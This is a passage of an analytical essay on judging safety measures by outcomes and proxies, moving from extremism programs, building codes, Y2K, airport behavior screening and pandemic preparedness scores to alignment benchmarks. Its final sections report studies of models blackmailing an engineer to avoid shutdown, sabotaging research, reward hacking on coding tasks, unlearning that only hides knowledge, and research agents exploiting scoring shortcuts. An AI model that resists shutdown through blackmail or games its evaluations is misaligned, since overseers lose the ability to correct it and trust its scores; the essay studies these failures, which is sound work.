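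Programs against violent extremism are even harder to judge, since most participants would never have attacked anyone. *Evaluations of countering violent extremism programs* (Charkawi, Dunn and Bliuc, 2024) reviewed 74 evaluations from 2001 to 2020. The evaluations rated 32% of the programs successful, 55% successful to a limited degree, and 8% failures. These ratings largely reflected the judgment of the people who ran the programs, others with a stake in them, or the evaluators themselves. Typical signs of success included a stronger sense of belonging and better critical thinking, which may well reduce violence but don't measure it. The 74 evaluations are probably not a fair sample either, because people who suspect that their program does nothing have little reason to commission an evaluation. *Evaluating Programmes to Prevent and Counter Extremism*, from CREST, a British center for research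 on security threats, reports that the overwhelming majority of such programs have never had a formal evaluation.

### Hurricanes, earthquakes and the year 2000

Building codes are much easier to evaluate, because storms and earthquakes recur and each one tests thousands of buildings. In 2004, Hurricane Charley struck Charlotte County, Florida, which had adopted stricter wind standards eight years earlier. The Institute for Business & Home Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, compared claims on houses built before and after the change. Owners of the newer houses filed 60% fewer claims, and those claims were 42% smaller per square foot. Together, these reductions mean the newer houses suffered about 77% less damage per square foot (0.40 × 0.58 ≈ 0.23).

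Some of that difference may come from age, since roofs weaken over time under any code. Researchers can reduce this effect by comparing houses built just before the code changed with houses built just after, and they can repeat the comparison after the next hurricane. They also don't have to worry about displacement, because strengthening one roof doesn't divert the hurricane to weaker ones.

Comparisons between whole countries are less trustworthy. In January 2010 a magnitude 7.0 earthquake killed more than 100,000 people in Haiti, and in February a far stronger one, magnitude 8.8, killed about 500 in Chile. Chile enforced strict building codes, which surely saved many lives. But Chile was also much richer, and Haiti's earthquake struck close to its crowded capital, so crediting the codes with the whole difference in deaths would exaggerate their effect.

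The Y2K repairs are harder to judge because the date change happened only once, so commentators compared countries. The U.S. Commerce Department estimated that the United States spent about $100 billion on repairs. Italy and South Korea did much less, and none of the three countries suffered serious disruption.

Skeptics took this as evidence that most of the money was wasted. They argued that if unrepaired software had threatened power stations and banks, the countries that neglected it should have had far more trouble. Many American schools and small businesses had also done little to prepare and had few problems.

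Defenders of the repairs reply that the countries that spent little still had some protection. They generally depended less on old custom-written software, which was the most expensive kind to repair. They also benefited from other countries' spending, because a manufacturer that corrected its software for American customers usually sold the same corrected version everywhere. The danger was also real. In Sheffield, England, an uncorrected date error led a hospital laboratory to give more than 150 pregnant women the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down syndrome.

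The comparison seems to show that the countries that spent most could have spent less without a disaster. It is much weaker evidence about what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything, because no country was in that position. A better test, which national spending totals cannot provide, would have compared organizations that repaired their old software with organizations that left similar software unrepaired.

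These cases suggest that, to learn from outcomes, an evaluator needs enough events, a comparison group that the program did not affect, and a threat that stays much the same. The Florida study came close to having all three. Hijackings were frequent enough, but nearly every major airport got detectors, and the hijackers could change their methods. The Y2K problem did not change in response to the repairs, but it occurred only once, and repairs made in one country spread to others.

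Comparing AI developers would be difficult for a similar reason. Even if there were catastrophes to count, a company that spent almost nothing on alignment research might have copied the published methods of one that spent heavily.

### Training the same model twice

Alignment researchers have a great advantage over people who study hijackings, who cannot observe what would have happened in 1973 without metal detectors. Alignment researchers can copy a partly trained model, train one copy with a new method and the other without it, and give both the same tests.

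Suppose researchers want to know whether a method reduces reward hacking. They give 5,000 coding tasks to each of two copies of a model, one trained with the method and one without. The copy trained without it cheats on 400 tasks (8%), and the other cheats on 100 (2%). Luck in the choice of tasks could plausibly account for less than one percentage point of the six-point difference, so there is little doubt that the difference is real for these two models and this kind of task.

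Showing that the method caused the difference takes more care. The ordinary copy should get an equal amount of some other training, because otherwise the difference might come from the amount of training rather than the method. The researchers should also train several pairs. Training involves random choices, such as the order in which the model sees its examples, so another pair might differ by two points or by ten. Testing one pair on five thousand tasks measures that pair precisely, but it is still only one trial of the method. Repeating the training of a very large model is expensive, so experiments with many pairs are more practical on small models or on short final stages of training.

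The same experiment can test for displacement. If a method penalizes cheating that a grader can see, the model may learn to cheat in ways the grader misses. Researchers can look for this by checking both copies for other kinds of misbehavior, including some that the method was not meant to change. They have far more control over what they observe than an economist who has to work with the attacks that happened to occur.

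For ordinary misbehavior, alignment researchers can get better evidence than almost any counterterrorism agency has. A funder can reasonably prefer a method that has repeatedly reduced cheating or deception in such experiments to one that has never been tried. Estimating the method's effect on a rare catastrophe from the same results is much harder.

Part of the difficulty is that detecting a change in very rare events takes a very large number of tasks. Suppose a model would attempt something catastrophic in one task out of a million, and a method halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to run about 47 million tasks with the method and another 47 million without it. If the rate were one in a billion, they would need about 47 billion of each.

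Even a very large test would not be enough if it left out the situations that matter, such as a real chance to escape human control. Training two copies makes the comparison between them fair, but both take the same tests, so any dangerous situation the tests leave out is missing for both.

Researchers could try to infer a method's effect on rare behavior from its effect on common behavior. This inference depends on the two behaviors having the same cause. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1,000 out of 100,000 test tasks. In 999 of them, it has picked up a bad habit, such as taking shortcuts that its graders used to reward. In the remaining one, it is pursuing a goal that would also lead it to seize control if it could. A method that removed every bad habit and left the goal untouched would reduce misbehavior in the experiment by 99.9%, but it would not reduce the risk of catastrophe from that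 goal.

If one disposition, such as a general willingness to deceive, produces both small lies and catastrophic ones, a method that weakens it could help with both. Researchers can look for signs of this by checking whether a method improves behavior in situations very unlike its training examples, as Anthropic did in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They can also repeat the experiment on increasingly large models to see whether the effect grows or fades. Good results would make a shared cause more likely, though they could not rule out a separate cause that appears only in more capable systems.

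Structural engineers make a similar inference when they use damage from moderate storms to predict damage from severe ones. They have some confidence in it because they know how wind lifts a roof and which fastenings give way first. Alignment researchers do not yet have a comparable account of why models misbehave, so they have much less reason to assume that a method that works on common failures will work on rare ones.

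## Proxy measures in airport security and pandemic preparedness

A researcher who judges a training method by its effect on common misbehavior, hoping it will also prevent rare catastrophes, is relying on a proxy. Medical researchers rely on proxies too, and they can often check them by following patients long enough to count the deaths.

### When a proxy can stand for an outcome

A drug trial that measures deaths is slow and needs many patients, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or the size of a tumor. This is called a surrogate endpoint, and it should at least correlate with the outcome it replaces, as high blood pressure does with strokes.

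In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a much stricter criterion. The treatment must change the surrogate, the surrogate must predict the outcome, and the surrogate must account for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. If two patients have the same surrogate reading, knowing which of them took the drug should not help a doctor predict who is more likely to die.

Suppose that 10% of heart patients with frequent extra heartbeats die within a year, and 5% of those with few. A drug suppresses the extra beats in 1,000 patients who had many. If Prentice's criterion holds, deaths should fall from 100 to 50. But suppose the drug also disturbs the heart in another way and kills another 75 patients. Then 125 die, 25 more than without the drug. The extra beats still predict death in untreated patients, and the drug still suppresses them, but the criterion fails because, among patients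 with few extra beats, 12.5% of those on the drug die, compared with 5% of those not taking it.

Something like this happened in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987. Doctors had good reasons to want to suppress extra beats after a heart attack, as *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains. In a common kind of extra beat, the left ventricle contracts before it has had time to fill, so the heart pumps too little blood. These beats can also turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills quickly.

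*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* describes a trial of 1,498 people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. Investigators gave 755 of them encainide or flecainide and the other 743 a placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, as *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes, but investigators stopped the trial early, after an average of ten months, because patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on the placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Deaths from irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, were 3.6 times as likely. Investigators then tested a third drug against a placebo and stopped that trial too, in 1992, because more patients were dying on the drug.

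A plausible mechanism and a real correlation were therefore not enough. A doctor treating patients one at a time would have seen the extra beats disappear and could easily have blamed any deaths on the original heart attack. Only a comparison with untreated patients showed the harm.

People usually take CAST as a reason to trust trials over reasoning about mechanisms. The philosopher Bennett Holman instead sees it mainly as a case of massive bias caused by the drug industry's financial interests. Both readings are useful to an evaluator, who should ask whether a proxy makes sense and who gains if it is chosen.

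A proxy that fails in one setting may still work in another. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticizes doctors for applying CAST's result to patients with quite different heart conditions without direct evidence. Meeting Prentice's criterion for one treatment also doesn't validate a proxy for others, because a new drug may cause harm in a new way. Checking the criterion requires counting outcomes with and without the treatment, which people who work to prevent rare disasters usually cannot do.

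### Watching passengers for signs of fear

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ran a program called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), in which officers tried to identify dangerous passengers by their behavior. By 2012, about 3,000 officers were working on it at 176 airports. The TSA had spent about $900 million on SPOT since 2007, according to *Aviation Security* (2013), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

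Officers worked in pairs and gave passengers points for signs of stress, fear or deception. The TSA estimated that officers needed less than 30 seconds to observe an average passenger. Anyone whose points passed a threshold got a pat-down, a bag search and some casual questions. If the points then passed a second threshold, the officers called the police.

Terrorists are so rare among passengers that the TSA could not measure how many its officers caught or missed. Its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), hired a contractor to test SPOT, the TSA's program for selecting passengers by their behavior, with a proxy. In the contractor's 2011 study, a passenger counted as "high-risk" if officers found a fraudulent document or a serious prohibited or illegal item, or if the police made an arrest. The study compared 23,265 passengers chosen for their behavior with 71,589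 chosen at random. SPOT was between 4 and 52 times more likely than random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on which of these outcomes the contractor counted.

GAO found that the comparison was unfair. The officers knew which passengers they had picked at random, so they may have searched them less carefully. The points system also favored SPOT, because passengers chosen for their behavior had already passed the first threshold when the search began, while those chosen at random started with few points or none. Both groups needed the same total before officers called the police, so the passengers chosen for their behavior met the police more often and had more chances to be arrested. Most of their arrests were for offenses such as outstanding warrants, public drunkenness and disorderly conduct, while every arrest in the random group involved a fraudulent document or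 a prohibited item.

Officers did not always choose passengers for the random searches randomly. At one airport, they called out whatever number came to mind, such as "seven," and picked the seventh passenger. Also, 61% of the random searches took place between July and September 2010, compared with 33% of the others, and summer travelers may differ from winter ones.

A more careful study could have corrected all of this, but it would still have used the same proxy. A suicide bomber may not look like a drug courier or a traveler with a forged visa in a queue, even though all three have something to hide. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, had warned in 2008 that researchers studying such methods were wrongly treating success in catching smugglers or people with outstanding warrants as success in catching terrorists. To rely on the proxy, the TSA needed evidence that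 officers who find more forged documents also find more attackers, which the study did not measure.

The program's everyday statistics had the same weakness. In the 2011 and 2012 fiscal years, officers at 49 airports sent about 61,000 passengers for extra screening. They referred 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365, or 0.6% of the 61,000. TSA officials told GAO that other agencies rarely, if ever, informed them whether any of these people had links to terrorism.

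GAO also examined four reviews, covering more than 400 studies from the past 60 years, of whether people can detect deception from behavior. The reviews found that people do so at chance or slightly better, with an accuracy of about 54%. If officers are equally accurate with liars and with honest people, they will suspect 54% of the liars and 46% of the honest passengers, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.54/0.46, or about 1.17. If one passenger in a million were dangerous, an officer's suspicion would raise the probability that a passenger was dangerous only to about 1.17 in a million. One of the reviews found that people with training in fields such as law enforcement did no better than anyone else. Another noted that people tend to move their hands and feet less when they lie, although most believe the opposite.

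### The dispute over SPOT

GAO recommended that the TSA limit spending on behavior detection until it had scientific evidence that the method worked, but DHS refused. It accused GAO of statistical errors that led to "misleading" conclusions, and of overlooking favorable research that DHS had not published for security reasons. It also objected that the studies of deception had little to do with airports. It argued that SPOT looked for fear and stress that justified a closer search, not for liars or terrorists specifically. DHS also warned that cutting one layer of airport security could weaken the others.

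GAO replied that it had repeated the contractor's analysis with the same methods and had read the unpublished research that DHS supplied. Some of the published studies did involve high stakes, such as a police interview with an accused murderer. In its own strategic plan, the TSA described the aim of behavior detection as finding people "with the intent to do harm."

The contractor reported that 14 of 41 behavioral signs were more common among high-risk passengers. GAO extended the analysis to the full set of records and found 18 such signs, but also 20 that were more common among other passengers. GAO considered the records too unreliable to determine which signs worked.

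DHS had a point about the research, because someone who lies in an experiment has much less at stake than someone carrying a bomb. Poor results in experiments therefore don't prove that officers at a checkpoint are useless. But DHS could not consistently reject those studies for not testing terrorists and then rely on its own study, in which the "high-risk" passengers were mostly people with forged papers, banned items or outstanding warrants. GAO had the stronger case, especially since it was asking for evidence and did not claim to have proved that the program failed.

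The disputed result had already influenced other decisions. In a 2012 analysis of the program's return on investment, the TSA used the contractor's study as evidence that the officers were effective. A companion analysis also assumed they could be effective and recommended adding 584 positions, at about $42 million a year.

Investigators at Newark airport found no formal quota for referrals, but officers widely believed that referring more passengers led to promotion, and most complained that their managers cared only about raising the numbers. The investigators also concluded that one manager had encouraged some profiling of passengers. The referral counts are an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once people or systems optimize for it. In 2012 the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered the TSA to tell supervisors that appraisals should not depend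 on high numbers of referrals or arrests.

### How the preparedness scores work

The TSA never got to compare its proxy with the outcome, but COVID-19 made that comparison possible for two pandemic preparedness scores. One of them, the Global Health Security Index, came out in October 2019, a few months before the virus spread around the world.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security developed the Global Health Security Index with the Economist Intelligence Unit. According to *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020), researchers use public information to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries, then combine the answers into a score from 0 to 100. The questions fall into six categories: prevention, detection and reporting, rapid response, the health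 system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment," which includes how effective the government is. In 2019 the United States came first with 83.5, and the average was 40.2.

In the World Health Organization's (WHO) voluntary Joint External Evaluation, national officials and outside experts assess a country together. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) lists 49 indicators in 19 areas, with each indicator scored from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity). The WHO designed the evaluation to help countries track their own progress, not to rank countries against each other, but politicians and researchers have used the scores to compare them.

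Both scores mainly measure whether a country has things like laboratories, plans and trained staff, which is easier to measure than how well these would work in an emergency. The two scores are strongly correlated (*r* = 0.82, where *r* runs from −1 to 1). If preparedness saves lives, countries' scores should be negatively correlated with their death rates.

### What COVID-19 deaths showed

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, countries that scored as better prepared tended to report more deaths. Haider and colleagues found that deaths per million people had a correlation of 0.31 with the Global Health Security Index and 0.37 with the Joint External Evaluation. Neither score was a good predictor of how soon a country detected its first case, which depended mostly on how many infected travelers were likely to have arrived from China.

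When Haider and colleagues controlled for other differences between countries, neither score significantly predicted deaths up to July 2020, but age did. Each additional percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with about 10% more deaths. This was an early sign that the puzzling correlation was related to the kind of country that scores well.

The correlation also changed over time. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared 20 countries, made up of large European Union members and the United Kingdom. He chose them because they were close together, had populations of roughly similar age and kept fairly reliable records. The table gives the correlation between their index scores and COVID-19 deaths per person.

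| Date | Correlation |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | 0.52 |
| End of 2020 | None |
| July 2021 | −0.55 |
| End of 2021 | −0.71 |

In July 2020, after the first wave, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia were among the five countries with the lowest death rates. A year later they were among the five with the highest. Goldschmidt compares them to a castle that looks strong because the enemy has not yet seriously attacked it. He thinks researchers who announced in 2020 that the index had failed judged it too soon.

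His own figures should also be read with caution. With only 20 countries, a correlation of −0.55 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.80 to −0.14. National income per person also predicted excess deaths slightly better than the index did (−0.71 against −0.69), so the index may have been little more than a proxy for national wealth.

Excess deaths are the number of deaths from all causes above what earlier years would lead one to expect. They make a fairer comparison than reported COVID-19 deaths, because a country with few tests and poor records can report few COVID-19 deaths however many people die. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, used estimates of excess deaths for 183 countries in 2020 and 2021, and also allowed for age. For each country, they calculated

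ratio = excess deaths / Σ (US death rate at age *i* × number of people aged *i*)

The denominator is the number of people who would have died if each age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. If that number is 10,000 for a country that had 18,000 excess deaths, its ratio is 1.8, which means it did worse than the United States after allowing for age.

The adjustment changed the correlation between the index and excess deaths from 0.11 to −0.39, and the relationship remained after Ledesma and colleagues allowed for national income. They concluded that preparing for pandemics reduces deaths during them.

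*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* reports a similar reversal. Three hundred days after a country's first case, a 10% higher index score was associated with 3% more reported deaths. Correcting for undercounted deaths changed this to 7% fewer, and also correcting for age changed it to 10% fewer, though only the last figure was close to statistical significance. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, likewise attribute much of the original puzzle to misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks in the countries with high scores.

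This result is not a satisfying resolution, because it depends on which estimates of excess deaths are used. Ledesma and colleagues took theirs from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research center in Seattle. When they repeated the analysis with estimates from the WHO and from *The Economist*, the relationship between the index and deaths disappeared. In countries that scored below 40, the Seattle institute's estimates were generally two to three times the WHO's.

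Nobody knows which estimates are right, because many of these countries do not register deaths reliably. All three groups fill the gaps with statistical models that predict deaths from other facts about a country. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the WHO and *The Economist* rely too much on reported deaths, and they cite a study in Zambia that found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count. Their argument is reasonable, but where an estimate comes largely from a model, a correlation with preparedness may partly reflect what the modelers assumed.

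Several of the researchers, including Isaac, worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which had helped to create the index. They published the unfavorable results alongside the favorable ones, so there is no sign they hid anything. Still, it would have been better if people with no stake in the index had chosen the main estimates.

### Preparedness or good government

Even if the correlation is real, it may not come from what people usually mean by preparedness. In the analysis by Ledesma and colleagues, the "risk environment" category had the strongest correlation with deaths, at −0.59. Government effectiveness, one of its parts, had a correlation of −0.60. The correlation was only −0.12 for practicing response plans and −0.03 for emergency response operations. The United States had the highest score, but 40 of the 57 high-income countries in the study did better after allowing for age.

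*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for 59 countries with complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024, so it did not rely on modeled death counts. Higher index scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But within advanced economies and emerging economies separately, the relationship was weaker and not statistically significant in most years. Jang and colleagues suggest reading the index as a sign of a country's general capacity, including its wealth and institutions, and not as a forecast of how it will do compared with similar countries.

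This conclusion also has limits. Few poor countries keep complete monthly records, so the sample leaned toward rich ones. With just 59 countries split into two groups, the study could easily have missed a small benefit from preparedness. Still, a government that wants to know whether a new emergency plan will save lives cannot learn much from the fact that rich, well-governed countries lost fewer people.

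The kind of disease may also matter. *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* (Jain, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) compared 91 countries and found that those with higher scores on the Joint External Evaluation had fewer deaths from communicable diseases in 2019, even after adjusting for national wealth, age and access to health care. It found no significant relationship between the scores and COVID-19 deaths twelve months into the pandemic. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that high-scoring countries had fewer deaths from influenza and pneumonia, but not from COVID-19.

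Jain and colleagues offer several explanations. Doctors already have tests and treatments for familiar diseases, while for COVID-19 countries had to create huge testing systems from almost nothing. Control also depended much more on whether people kept their distance and wore masks, and politicians made decisions that public health agencies would normally make. If this is right, the Joint External Evaluation is a decent proxy for preparedness for the outbreaks that happen every year, but a poor one for the rare event people fear most. An evaluator who had checked it only against ordinary outbreaks would have trusted it too much.

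### Finding gaps and predicting outcomes

The international panel that reviewed the response to COVID-19 saw the preparedness scores' failure to predict outcomes as a reason for a "fundamental reassessment" of how to measure preparedness. Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023) defend the scores in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* They question the data, as others had, but mainly argue that the scores were built to show a country what it lacks, so that it can fix the gap or ask donors for help, and not to predict deaths.

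Predictive validity is the degree to which a measure forecasts the outcome it stands for. Stoto and colleagues accept it as a good test in some cases, such as infection control, where hospitals that follow the rules should have fewer deaths after surgery. They consider it a poor test for a country's pandemic response, which is complicated because a laboratory or a plan helps only if political leaders use it well and people trust them. They see the capacities that the scores measure as necessary for a good response but not sufficient. They add that countries can hold each other accountable for building a laboratory, but not for having good leaders.

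A fire inspector's checklist can show that a building has no extinguishers, which is worth knowing even if the total score is a poor predictor of which buildings will burn. But the checklist is useful only because people have other evidence that extinguishers put out fires. Likewise, the claim that a capacity is necessary for a good pandemic response is a claim about outcomes, and somebody has to test it. If rapid laboratory testing is necessary, for instance, countries without it should do badly even when their leaders are excellent.

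The defense therefore works only for some uses of the scores. A health ministry that has already decided to improve its preparedness can use them to choose what to fix next. A donor choosing whether to fund pandemic preparedness or malaria nets needs to know how many deaths a higher score prevents, which can't be determined from a list of gaps. It is also hard to argue both that the index was never meant to predict deaths and that its correlation with deaths shows that preparedness works. Ledesma and colleagues come close to this when they describe the index as an inventory of resources and plans, not a predictive model, but also conclude that their results confirm the value of preparing.

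A pandemic did occur, and its millions of deaths gave researchers an observable outcome to compare with the preparedness scores. They had data from more than 180 countries and still disagreed about whether the scores were valid. The answer depended on the date, whether they counted reported or excess deaths, whose estimates they used, whether they compared rich countries with poor ones, and what they thought the scores were for. The large number of countries also makes the test look stronger than it was, since all of them faced the same virus. A disease that mainly killed children would have hit countries with young populations hardest, and might have produced a quite different correlation between scores and deaths.

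The designers could have prevented part of this disagreement by stating in 2019 which deaths they would count, over what period, and what result would be evidence against the index. Some death records would still have been missing, but neither critics nor defenders could have chosen the test after seeing the results. Designers of AI safety benchmarks could do the same for the failures they expect their scores to predict.

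## Proxy measures in alignment research

Health researchers were eventually able to compare preparedness scores with COVID-19 deaths. Alignment researchers have no catastrophes to compare their scores with, so they depend more on argument to connect their measurements to the outcomes they fear. The table lists their main proxies and the assumptions under which a good result on today's models is also reassuring about a more capable one.

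| Proxy | Example | Assumption needed |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior benchmark | The share of harmful requests a model refuses, including disguised ones | The later model will face similar situations and won't have new abilities or reasons to act differently |
| Honesty test | Researchers find out what a model believes, then see whether it contradicts this under pressure | Researchers can still find out what the later model believes, even if it lies better |
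| Reading of internal states | A detector responds to activity inside the model that usually accompanies harmful text | The later model works in a similar enough way for the detector to function |
| Small model given a flaw | Researchers train in a hidden bad habit, then see whether a method finds it or removes it | Flaws that arise by accident in the later model resemble the implanted ones |

Two proxies can disagree about the same model. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and they usually judge success by a low score on a quiz about the subject. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined individual neurons inside such models and found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so the quiz alone would have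 made these methods look much better than they were.

Internal readings are not always better than ordinary tests. The neurons selected by Shone and Dunlap detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

When researchers implant a flaw in a model, they know what an audit should find. Anthropic has released AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with hidden behaviors, so that researchers can count how many an auditing method finds. Behavior benchmarks are much more common, and researchers have studied their weaknesses most closely.

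### Safety scores and general capability

A model's score on a safety benchmark can rise because the model has become safer or because it has become better at nearly everything. Ren and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in *Safetywashing*, using data on dozens of models. Models that do well on one test of knowledge or reasoning tend to do well on others, so a single weighted combination of the results (the first principal component) captures much of the difference between models. They used this combination as each model's capability score, then calculated how strongly the scores on each safety benchmark correlated with it.

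Ren and colleagues found that scores on many AI safety benchmarks correlated strongly with models' general capability and with the amount of computing power used in training. They concluded that a developer could present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety, which they called "safetywashing." They proposed that safety research should aim at goals that researchers can empirically separate from general capability.

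Suppose five models have capability scores of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and score 42, 51, 63, 70 and 81 on a safety benchmark. The next model will probably score above 81 even if its developer does no alignment research, so a funder can't tell from that improvement what alignment research adds.

A benchmark with a high correlation may still measure the right thing, since a model that knows more may really make fewer false statements, which benefits its users. The correlation shows only that the benchmark is a poor guide to which research needs extra money. Random scores would also have a low correlation, so a low correlation isn't enough to recommend a benchmark. The study covered models from 2024 or earlier, and the same benchmarks may behave differently today.

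Researchers can largely avoid the problem by comparing copies of one model trained with and without a method, as long as the two copies remain equally capable. They still need a benchmark that measures something important.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 170 (81%) test only for known risks, such as harmful answers to a fixed list of prompts. Another 33 look for new examples of risks that people already expect. Only two uncovered behavior that nobody had foreseen. Only 38% of the benchmarks base their definitions on an established framework, and 68% test a single exchange with the model, although a model that works alone for hours has many more chances to go wrong.

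Most of the benchmarks (79%) also reduce safety to a pass rate, which counts an insulting joke and instructions for making a weapon as one failure each. Only 36 distinguish between degrees of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

Pass rates also ignore how often a situation comes up. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in real use. For example, Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. These look like similar results. But in a collection of real conversations, about 0.05% of queries concerned self-harm and 0.14% were hateful or toxic, so the expected rates of harmful answers are

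self-harm: 0.022 × 0.0005 ≈ 1 in 90,000 queries

hate and toxicity: 0.049 × 0.0014 ≈ 1 in 15,000 queries

This correction is sensible for everyday harms but helps much less with catastrophic ones, because nobody knows how often a future model will get a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe.

Small differences between scores are often unreliable too. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used AI benchmarks, 29 of which had largely stopped distinguishing between the best models. It also cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

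### Teaching Claude Why

Even a well-designed benchmark can lose its value if developers train a model on similar cases. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic trained a model on cases similar to a benchmark's and then checked it with separate tests.

Anthropic had found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues used three such tests, known as honeypots because each tempts the model to do something wrong: blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 gave in 22% of the time on average.

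The researchers first had Claude write scenarios like the honeypots, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well, and trained the model on them. The rate of misbehavior fell only to 15%, even though every transcript showed an assistant resisting almost the same temptation.

Next, they changed how the assistant explained itself. They generated the transcripts with added instructions, such as to act openly and leave final decisions to humans, and removed these instructions before training. The assistant still did the right thing in every transcript, but now it was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons. Training on the best version of these transcripts cut the rate to about 3%.

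The researchers then tried examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice, and the assistant gave a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Unlike in the honeypots, the assistant itself faced no temptation and only gave advice.

| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehavior on the honeypots |
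|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Cases like the honeypots, good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of cases, with ethical reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of cases with reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

(A token is a word or part of a word.)

The last two methods look equally good on the honeypots alone, apart from the resources they require. But the model trained to give advice did best overall on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which tests for many other kinds of misbehavior. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on cases like the honeypots reduced misbehavior on the honeypots but not on the separate audit measures. They call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

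Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on artificial honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those honeypots.

The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, few of which had anything to do with blackmail. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behavior. About 12,000 of the stories showed characters setting healthy boundaries or staying calm in difficult conversations, but the researchers don't know whether those themes matter or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would work as well.

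The advice format achieved little without very good answers. To produce these, Claude wrote a first answer and then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the honeypot rate was 19%, barely better than with no training. Teaching principles therefore may not always work better than teaching behavior. The researchers also compared many versions of their training data on the honeypots. Because they partly selected the advice method for its honeypot score, its result on the wider audit is better evidence.

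That audit is still a proxy, and the same company designed it. Most of the experiments used small or mid-sized Claude models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out that their tests would miss situations in which Claude would do serious harm. The experiment is nonetheless a rare case in which researchers could see a safety score improve much more than the behavior it was supposed to represent.

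Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), a colleague at Anthropic, was more pessimistic about alignment training as a whole, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a researcher's assessment, not an experiment, but it fits the earlier results, in which the obvious method failed and the successful one took many attempts. A funder should probably assume that a new method works only on cases like its training examples until its developers show otherwise.

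### Goodhart's law

The honeypot scores stopped tracking good behavior in general once researchers trained models on similar cases, which is an example of Goodhart's law. The same thing can happen when researchers use a score to choose between methods.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set AI agents to work on a small version of a serious alignment problem, how people could supervise systems smarter than themselves. A weak model labels examples, some of them wrongly, and a stronger model has to learn from those labels. The score is

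recovered gap = (strong model's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − weak model's accuracy)

"Best possible" here means the strong model's accuracy when it learns from correct labels. If the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels but reaches 75% with the weak model's labels, then the strong model gains 15 of a possible 20 points, and the score is 0.75.

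When judging answers to math problems, the agents found that the most frequent answer to each problem was often correct, so they could score well by picking it without learning anything about supervision. On a coding task, they identified which AI model had written each solution and which models tended to be right. Despite trying hard to remove such shortcuts, Wen and colleagues eventually let the agents optimize only a third task, judging chat replies, and used math and coding to check whether the methods carried over.

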